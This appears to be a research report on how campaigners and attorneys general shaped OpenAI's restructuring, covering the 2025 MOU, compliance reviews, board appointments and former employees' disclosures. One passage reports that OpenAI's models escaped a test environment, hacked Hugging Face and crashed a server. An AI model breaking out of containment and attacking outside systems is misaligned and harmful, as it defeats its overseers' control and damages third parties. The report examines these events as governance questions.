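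The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argues that OpenAI's new plan would remove the charity board's formal control over its for-profit subsidiary, which the board had already tried and failed to use in November 2023. OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources into the subsidiary in 2019, and the petitioners accepted that move as lawful only because the board clearly controlled the subsidiary. They also objected to how OpenAI shared out its profits. They estimated that the charity would receive nothing for years and then no more than 2% for the foreseeable future.

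They asked Bonta to file a lawsuit that would halt the restructuring while he dealt with the abuses, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and transfer those assets to one or more independent nonprofits. They had concluded that OpenAI's board could not protect the assets.

Several newspapers described this as an attempt to block the conversion. But Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, told Politico in an interview reproduced in the foundation's *News Round-Up*, "This isn't about trying to stop the conversion." He wanted the assets to stay in public hands, which was also the Blue Cross remedy.

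### The "Not for Private Gain" letter

In Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Bonta and Jennings published on April 23, the signatories demanded instead that the charity keep control. They argued that no payment could make up for losing it.

The letter carries 37 signatures, from 35 people and two organizations. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI at some time between 2017 and 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, omitting Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser whose name comes first on the letter. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* correctly counted ten, including Hedley. Five of the ten had also joined an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit less than two weeks earlier. The other signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz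 and Geoffrey Hinton, and professors at several law schools.

The argument begins with the charity's purpose, which OpenAI's articles of incorporation give as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means a system that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. The signatories pointed out that building AGI is only one way to serve the charity's purpose. OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, makes the same distinction. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and well-intentioned project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI could hardly promise this if its purpose were to build AGI itself.

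The legal rule comes from *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case. People who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning the charity has no legal power to take it. On this reading, a vote by OpenAI's directors could not make the plan valid, even if none of them had a financial interest in it.

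To show that the plan was such a threat, the signatories listed six safeguards and compared the structure OpenAI had used since 2019 with the one it proposed.

| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | Yes | No |
| Attorneys general can enforce the leaders' duty to that purpose | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the charity owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
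| A majority of directors must be independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the charity if OpenAI builds it | Yes | No, by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a careful project close to AGI | Yes | Unknown |

In May 2023 Altman himself had told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and he had listed these safeguards: nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, an independent board, the profit caps and the charity's rights over AGI. The signatories asked what had changed between then and September 2024.

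They then turned to price, which had been the focus of Public Citizen and the California coalition. California courts have held that a charity must use gifts for the purpose they were given for, however worthy another use might be. OpenAI promised one of the best-resourced charities in history, but a charity that funded schools and hospitals would not be ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The charity also could not buy its influence back, because nobody was selling control of a comparable company. The signatories cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate.

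They added that OpenAI was not offering a premium for control anyway. By OpenAI's own description, the charity would exchange its existing economic interest for shares of equivalent value, so it would receive nothing for giving up control.

OpenAI's main defense was that it could not compete with rivals that could offer investors and recruits conventional shares. The signatories replied that a competitive advantage serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI first, and that the best reason to think so was OpenAI's duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. This is a good reply, but it does not fully resolve the problem. A charity in charge of a laboratory that nobody will fund has little influence over AGI, and directors could reasonably believe that raising money was the way to protect their mission.

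OpenAI had told the court that investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the profit caps unfamiliar. The signatories' narrower, more useful point was that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying the capital structure required removing the charity from control. They also wanted to keep the caps, but they treated capital structure and control as separate questions, which OpenAI had not done until its revised plan.

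The letter's evidence against OpenAI could also cast doubt on the value of nonprofit control, a weakness the signatories acknowledged in a footnote. To show that OpenAI did not deserve trust, they cited rushed safety tests, a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and restrictive agreements with departing staff, all of which happened under nonprofit control. They answered that the charitable duty was enforceable and that somebody should enforce it.

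For that reason they asked for more than a halt to the restructuring. They gave the attorneys general 13 questions for OpenAI, including what alternatives the board had considered and whether it had approved funding that depended on the restructuring. They asked the officials to preserve all six safeguards. They also wanted most of the board's directors to have no financial interest in the business, and the board to have enough staff and money to supervise it. Finally, they asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

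### What OpenAI announced on May 5

OpenAI had not publicly changed its position when the letter appeared. A spokesperson told Goldman that the restructuring would strengthen the nonprofit and that the business would become a PBC like Anthropic and xAI, but did not say that the nonprofit would control it. Twelve days later, OpenAI said the nonprofit would control the business.

In a letter to employees that OpenAI published, Altman said the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions with" the offices of both attorneys general. Under the new plan, the business would still become a PBC and drop its profit caps. SiliconANGLE (2025) found only "one key difference" between the two plans, which was control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the new arrangement as "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring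 That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

That put the outcome at the fourth level, legal control, but OpenAI had so far only announced it. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ProMarket that a charity with a minority of the shares would need extra voting rights, and that outsiders did not yet know who would choose the directors. 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* (2025), an interview with Whitmer recorded eight days after the announcement, warned that without further protections the plan would keep the appearance of nonprofit control "while gutting its substance". The attorneys general negotiated for another five months before settling the terms.

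### Who can claim credit

The claims look quite different once the demands stand beside the dates.

| Who pressed | First known step | What they wanted | Did the May announcement match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | January 2024 | Dissolve the charity and give its value to independent foundations | No |
| Musk | Lawsuit in early 2024, bid in February 2025 | Stop the conversion, or buy the charity's interest | In part |
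| Delaware's attorney general | October 2024 | Put the mission first, keep the charity in control and treat it fairly | Yes, on control |
| Meta | December 2024 | Stop the conversion | In part |
| California coalition | January 2025 | Value the assets and transfer them to independent charities | No |
| "Not for Private Gain" signatories | April 2025 | Keep the charity in control, with all six safeguards | Yes, on control |

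The boldest claim comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California groups that includes LatinoProsperity, one of the petition's two leaders. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition calls itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate and says this led OpenAI to abandon its plan.

The dates do not support the first half of that claim. In October 2025 Bonta said that his investigation had run for a year and a half, which puts its start in about April 2024. The coalition first wrote to him in January 2025. Even if Bonta rounded up, his office was already calling the investigation ongoing in Lamerdin's letter of December 2024. The petition may have widened the inquiry or made a quiet approval more embarrassing, which would be a real contribution, but a smaller one than starting the inquiry.

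Public Citizen has a better claim to have helped start it. Two of its letters reached Bonta's office before April 2024, and one of them named the deputy who later questioned OpenAI. Like Weissman, Lamerdin relied on the principle that a charity's assets remain permanently dedicated to its purpose. But any charity lawyer in California would begin with that principle, and by then Altman's dismissal and Musk's lawsuit had made OpenAI's charitable status a national story. Public Citizen had also asked the state to stop treating OpenAI as a nonprofit, which is close to the opposite of what happened.

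"Not for Private Gain" asked for almost exactly what OpenAI conceded on control, but it appeared only twelve days beforehand. A board is unlikely to have reconsidered the structure of a $300 billion company from scratch in that time. However, the attorneys general may well have known the argument before the public did. Whitmer, who signed the letter, had also been making submissions to both of them through his organization, and 80,000 Hours described him in November 2025 as having followed the restructuring closely for a year.

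The focus of California's inquiry may also have changed. The questions reported from Lamerdin's December letter concerned assets and their value, while the concession in May concerned control. The campaign for nonprofit control could have helped cause that shift, as could Delaware. Jennings's office says that keeping the charity in control was one of its three aims from the start of its review, although it said so only after the deal was done.

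OpenAI's mention of "civic leaders" is weaker evidence of the campaigners' influence than it first appears. In a letter to Bonta on May 15, OpenAI (2025) said it had set up a commission to learn from civic leaders "who share its vision", and it discussed its "detractors" separately in the same passage. The leaders the board heard from may therefore have been people OpenAI had invited, and may not have included anyone who signed a petition or an open letter.

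The evidence that the attorneys general influenced the decision is much stronger. OpenAI named both offices when it announced the decision. The Delaware Department of Justice says that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides of the negotiation agree that the talks influenced the result, which matters because elected officials have a reason to claim credit. Neither account mentions a particular campaign.

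Musk's lawsuit is a serious alternative explanation for the reversal. The Associated Press (2025) reported that in the week before it, a federal judge dismissed some of his claims and sent others to a trial in 2026. A court might now examine the conversion after it was complete, and keeping the charity in control would weaken Musk's complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. OpenAI did not cite the suit as a reason, but this is weak evidence because it would have been reluctant to credit a man it accused of "harassment and misinformation". However, the trial was scheduled for after SoftBank's deadline, while the attorneys general could obstruct the conversion before then. Bonta's office had also refused to join Musk's case, which suggests that it was not simply following his lead. The suit probably made the original plan riskier without being enough to stop it.

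Investors' interests explain the form of OpenAI's concession better than they explain why it conceded. Investors had agreed to fund a company that was trying to separate from its charity, and there is no sign that they asked it not to. They needed ordinary shares without caps on returns, and OpenAI kept that part of its plan. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", and he told reporters that SoftBank remained committed to its full investment. Microsoft had not yet agreed. If investors had insisted on removing the charity, OpenAI would have had much more reason to fight.

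OpenAI may also have asked for more than it expected to get. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, called the December plan "quite an ambit claim", meaning an opening demand that leaves room to bargain. If so, OpenAI gave up less in the reversal than it seemed to. Only the board's papers could show whether the directors had a fallback in mind. Even if they did, OpenAI would have needed someone with the power to refuse its first offer before it fell back.

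The two attorneys general were the main cause of the reversal, and the financing deadline made their objections expensive to resist. The people who argued for nonprofit control probably contributed, because they gave the officials a detailed argument for the outcome they obtained and showed that influential people would support it. Whitmer claims about as much, crediting advocates with giving the attorneys general "wind at their back" against a wealthy opponent. Public Citizen may have helped start California's investigation, but not determine its outcome. The California coalition kept up pressure over the assets, but its petition seems to have had little effect on the question of control. Meta's letter also seems to have had little effect, because it reached an office that was already investigating and added an argument that the office hardly needed.

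## What campaigners asked for and what the October 2025 agreement gave

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that its charity would keep control of the business, but it did not specify what that control would involve. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the details until late October, while campaigners kept trying to influence them. California put its terms in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI dated October 27, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents contain about 20 commitments, most of which appear in both.

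### The demands after the reversal

On May 12, a week after OpenAI's announcement, the group behind the April open letter wrote to both attorneys general again. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the charity could choose every director of the business and still fail to control it. The charity had full power to manage the business under the old structure, but as an ordinary controlling shareholder it would do little more than elect directors. Those directors would have to balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns, as at any public benefit corporation (PBC). If the charity fired them for putting profit first, their replacements would owe the same duty and might have to make the same decision.

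The group therefore asked the attorneys general to change the duty. It wanted OpenAI's mission and Charter to take priority over every other interest under the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company and sets its basic rules. It also wanted either strong powers for the charity, including the power to fire directors and executives, or some other independent way to enforce the mission. In April it had protested the loss of the caps on investors' profits and of the charity's ownership of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It left both issues aside this time but insisted that neither loss was minor.

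The California coalition wanted the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit, according to Business Standard. OpenAI had answered the coalition's April petition by saying, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). In its May 15 letter to Bonta, OpenAI said it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law.

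Other campaigners focused on conflicts of interest and secrecy. The OpenAI Files, a dossier from the watchdog groups The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, documented the business interests of Sam Altman and the directors. In an August 2025 open letter, campaigners pressed OpenAI to tell the public more about what the restructuring would change.

### What the attorneys general obtained

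The table compares the main demands with the MOU that the California Attorney General (2025) published and with the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its own terms. "Foundation" refers to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity's new name.

| Demand | Who made it | Term agreed | Result | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mission before profit | Not For Private Gain | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance it against profit elsewhere | Partly granted | Attorneys general |
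| Let the charity hire and fire the leaders of the business | Not For Private Gain | Sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them, no direct power over executives | Partly granted | Foundation, attorneys general |
| Protect the charity's powers from dilution | Not For Private Gain | Foundation must approve six kinds of change | Granted | Foundation, attorneys general |
| Give the charity staff and information | Not For Private Gain | The business supplies what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Granted on paper | Foundation, attorneys general |
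| Keep directors free of conflicting interests | The OpenAI Files, Not For Private Gain | Majority of independent directors, as judged by the board of the business | Partly granted | Attorneys general |
| Keep the Charter's promises | Not For Private Gain | The business publishes the Charter as its guiding principles | Partly granted | Attorneys general |
| Tell the public more | August 2025 letter | Annual public report on the mission, but key contracts stay private | Partly granted | Attorneys general |
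| Move the assets to an independent nonprofit | California coalition | None | Refused | Nobody |
| Keep the profit caps | Not For Private Gain, in April | None | Refused | Nobody |
| Keep AGI under the charity's ownership | Not For Private Gain, in April | None | Refused | Nobody |

Campaigners got most of what they wanted on safety decisions and much less on profits and AGI. The coalition's main demand, that the company hand over all its assets, was specific but failed outright, probably because the company could not have met it and carried on as before.

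It is unclear how many of the terms resulted from campaigners' pressure. The rule on safety decisions resembles the first request in the May 12 letter, but Delaware says it had wanted to give the safety mission priority since it began its review in 2024. A lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group had been asking for the Charter's protection since April. Neither office has publicly attributed any term to a particular letter.

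Bonta also made it a priority to keep OpenAI in California, though none of the demands in the table concerned the company's location. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this as an achievement alongside protecting charitable assets and putting safety first, and the MOU opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue.

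### How the Foundation could sell its shares and keep control

The Foundation owns two kinds of stock in the business. Its ordinary shares, 26% of the total at closing, entitle it to part of the business's value. Its Class N stock gives it control. While it holds that stock, the Foundation alone can appoint the directors. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself, create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights.

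Other shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. The Foundation chooses the replacements.

Suppose the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares to other investors at the closing valuation.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's ordinary shares | 26% | 0% |
| Proceeds of the sale | None | About $130 billion |
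| Foundation appoints every director | Yes | Yes |
| Proportion of other investors' shares needed to remove a director | 90% | 67% |
| Largest part of the board they could remove in 12 months | One-third | One-third |

The other investors hold 74% of the shares, and a removal needs two-thirds of all the votes, so holders of about 90% of their shares would have to support it. If the Foundation sold its shares, two-thirds would be enough. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could block a removal by itself before the sale but not afterwards.

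*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), written with Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, presents this possibility as a risk for investors. They would own a company whose controlling charity had no financial interest in its share price. Someone who cares mainly about the mission might find that attractive. Bracy and Aguilar, both members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock offerings, to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it goes public.

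Campaigners have more reason to fear the reverse, in which the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares and gives up Class N. Under the MOU, the Foundation's board makes that decision, and most of its members are also directors of the business. They would still owe a duty to the charity's mission when making the decision, so an attorney general could challenge it as a breach.

### Safety decisions and who makes them

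The agreement required OpenAI to state in the certificate of incorporation that the directors of the business may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain had called for the certificate to apply this rule to every decision.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which neither the MOU nor the certificate defines. Releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon surely counts. Lobbying against a safety law might not, although the company's commercial interests could conflict with its mission there too. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

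The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the business also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety-related actions. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot be a director of the business, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive.

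Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that the charity had ever made the business follow its values. Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its requests for more information had held up others. He reported no resistance to these requests.

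Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, though he was under oath. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that outsiders still don't know when or why the committee used its powers. The agreement may not have caused the delays, since the committee's authority dates from 2024.

### What the charity gained and lost in money

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. The stake reported that January was far smaller, at $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation used. The coalition's petition and Musk's bid had both put pressure on the earlier figure. Delaware's financial adviser was also examining whether the charity was getting a fair deal, so campaigners can claim some credit for the increase, but probably not all of it.

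In return the charity lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps. A simple calculation shows when that matters. Let C be the most that investors could take under the caps and V the total the company eventually pays out. If V is larger than C, the old structure gave the charity V − C, and the new one gives it 0.26V. The two are equal when

V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

The charity does better under the new structure than under the old one unless payouts exceed the caps by more than about a third. This calculation ignores further dilution, the charity's small previous stake (reportedly about 2%) and its new warrant. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders can't estimate whether payouts will pass that point. But the caps were designed for the case in which AGI made the company extraordinarily profitable, and that is the case in which the public loses most from the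 change.

The warrant, a right to receive more shares, makes up some of the difference. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years", but has not said how much. Not For Private Gain interpreted this as a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years and raised the concern that the Foundation would favor speed over caution. If OpenAI instead measures the price only at the end of 15 years, the Foundation has less reason to hurry.

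New investment also reduces the Foundation's percentage stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation now owns about 22.3% of the business, a holding worth $190 billion.

The charity received no payment for the loss of its claim to AGI. OpenAI no longer excludes AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology, an exclusion that had left the charity free to keep AGI off the market. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until someone verifies that AGI exists or until 2030, whichever comes first.

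### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change and charge the Foundation for them. He cannot veto it, so if he objects and OpenAI goes ahead anyway, he has to go to court.

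The MOU names San Francisco's Superior Court for such disputes, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. This makes its commitments enforceable duties, the hardest kind of change to undo. But the MOU sets no fines, and its terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so campaigners have no obvious way to sue under it. They can only bring evidence to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

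The Foundation made these promises, but a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the MOU on its behalf, so the charity relied on a lawyer from the business it was promising to supervise. The MOU also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, provided by the business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

### The first year of compliance

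In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed the 20 main commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed" compliance with eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It considered three potentially broken. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, including the annual report, which OpenAI had not published. Bonta's office may know much more, since senior managers of the business must be available to meet with it every quarter.

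One of the three suspected breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but said there was no need to stop it. They resumed testing on July 7, three days after the models crashed an internal server.

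These decisions were poor, but they don't establish a breach of the rule, which governs what directors may consider. There is no public evidence that any director weighed profit against safety here, or that the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

The complaint about staffing is stronger. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had anyone working full-time on overseeing the business. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That description sits oddly with the power of the Foundation's committee to halt the release of a model. Still, the business only has to supply what the Foundation "reasonably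 requires". If the Foundation has not asked for staff, the business may not have broken its promise, even though the oversight is weak.

The suspected breach over independent directors would be the hardest to prove, because the MOU lets the board of the business decide for itself whether commercial ties compromise a director's judgment. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, whose companies are both OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

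In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own safety policy required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

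### Checking the OpenAI Report Card

In October 2026, a year after the agreement, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company on its promises. The campaigners were not neutral, as they had already complained to Bonta in May about the lack of independent oversight. In a release from the Economic Security Project, another campaigner urged him to "revisit his agreement". OpenAI does not appear to have answered the Report Card, but its earlier statements address several of the charges.

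The Report Card is right that the boards overlap. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, and OpenAI met the minimum requirement by adding one Foundation director who does not. The description of that appointment as "last minute" is less fair, since OpenAI made it seven weeks before the deadline.

It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the charity's mission during the restructuring. OpenAI did change the wording. In its tax filing for 2022, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

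But a tax filing only describes a charity's purpose. The legal purpose is in its founding documents. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted that purpose in April 2025, and the wording it quoted did not include "safely". The MOU then left the purpose unchanged. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives the same mission, and OpenAI still mentions safety when it explains the mission on its website.

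A better version of the complaint concerns the old business's operating agreement. It described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", and it put that mission ahead of profit in every decision. The word "safe" was lost when the agreement was replaced. The replacement has a special rule for safety decisions, which is more precise than the old wording but covers much less.

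The MOU obliges the business to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, which arguably includes its safety committee. The Report Card states that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff that committee properly, but the MOU contains no such clause. According to the Report Card's full text, OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years. OpenAI had closed at least one of them, Superalignment, in 2024, but the Report Card's summary gives the impression that all four closures came after the restructuring.

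The charge of "self-dealing" rests on documents from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Their shareholdings created a conflict of interest. Whether the contract was self-dealing depends on who took part in the decision and whether the price was fair, and the Report Card's account covers neither. OpenAI agreed in the MOU to maintain a policy on such conflicts but has not disclosed the policy's details.

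### Why OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano

On September 9, 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation, a member of its safety committee and a non-voting observer on the board of the business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards.

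OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's version of this requirement clearly allows a new appointment, but California's says "at least one current NFP director" must serve only on the nonprofit (NFP) board. Christiano counts if "current" means a director when the deadline arrives. If it means a director in October 2025, he does not, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the board of the business. Both the Report Card and Not For Private Gain treat the clause as allowing a new director, so there may be no dispute.

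Christiano has no vote on the board of the business because of the deadline. Without it, OpenAI might well have put him on both boards, as it did with Vélez and Vince seven weeks earlier. The deadline doesn't explain why OpenAI chose a safety researcher, since a third banker would also have satisfied the clause.

The Hugging Face incident is a plausible reason for that choice. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and on August 4 the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to the company (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They did not demand a new director. California was also investigating the incident, and in November it sued OpenAI over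 its testing (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

Before the incident, campaigners had already asked for someone much like Christiano. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called for a new, independent Foundation director with expertise in safety and security decisions. It repeated the request in September 2026, shortly before the appointment and probably too late to affect the search. The 2025 request came early enough to do so, but OpenAI has not cited it.

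OpenAI may also have wanted Christiano's government experience. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) relayed criticism that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation. But he was an uncomfortable choice because, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

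The appointment came 50 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident and 49 days before the anniversary of the recapitalization, so the timing doesn't show whether the incident or the deadline prompted it. The deadline was the main reason for creating a seat on only the Foundation's board, and the incident probably made a safety expert more attractive. Campaigners may have influenced both the clause and the choice of person, but no public record shows that they did. Knowing when OpenAI first approached Christiano would help, because an approach before the incident would rule out the incident as the reason for choosing him.

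## What former employees disclosed and what followed

Outsiders rarely see how an AI developer makes its decisions. The public doesn't know, for example, when OpenAI first approached Paul Christiano or whether its directors discussed the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Former employees can supply some of this information. Since 2024 they have exposed a contract, asked for protection for people who speak out, tried to give evidence in a lawsuit and warned that their former employers are endangering everyone. All four drew attention, but only some led to change.

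### How far to trust a former employee

Former employees are most useful when they can produce a document, because readers can check it themselves. When they describe a meeting, readers have to trust the former employees' memory and honesty. Their predictions about what future AI systems will do are expert opinions, and an expert who never worked at the company might predict just as well.

Criticism from a former employee can be more believable when it puts their own money at risk. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", over time. Someone who holds vested shares in a company loses money if their criticism lowers its value, so they have a reason to keep quiet. Critics who have moved to a competitor may have the opposite incentive, and some people leave after a quarrel and want to settle it in public. Their criticism may still be right, but these motives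 are a reason to look for confirmation.

Selection is a harder problem, because people who resign over safety and then talk about it are not typical of the staff. Colleagues who stayed may think the danger is exaggerated, or they may agree and prefer to work on it from inside. Others may be afraid to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues with similar concerns might stay silent rather than risk being fired.

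### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

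OpenAI threatened to take back what departing employees had already earned if they did not sign a non-disparagement clause, whereas companies often pay extra for signing one. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes OpenAI's provision as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

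The agreements also distorted what the public heard. Until that week, the public couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing against OpenAI was content or had signed an agreement, because the agreement forbade signers to reveal that they had signed.

Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reported that Altman replied the day after the first story. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted the exit papers had contained a provision for canceling equity, but said he had not known about it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him apologizing and calling the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

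Piper then published a second story based on leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and two other executives had signed papers containing the equity provisions. Some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign the exit agreement. Altman's signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read the provision. Without the documents, readers would have had only his word against that of former employees.

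On May 23, OpenAI completed a six-day reversal by writing to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the non-disparagement clause, and that it was releasing most of them from it. OpenAI also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

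OpenAI said it had never used the power it was giving up, so it lost little by conceding. Refusing could have done more harm, because every current employee with shares now knew that the company might threaten to take them. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the first story. Although former employees supplied the evidence, most of the pressure on OpenAI may well have come from current staff. The story also broke just after two high-profile departures, when reporters were already asking why people were leaving OpenAI.

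Managers could put the clause back into future contracts, so removing it was only a change of policy. The releases would be harder to undo, since OpenAI gave them in writing to people who no longer worked there. Neither change affected who controls OpenAI, but both made it safer for former employees to criticize the company, and several soon did.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could provide some of this information, they argued, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal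 acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from acts that were not yet illegal.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
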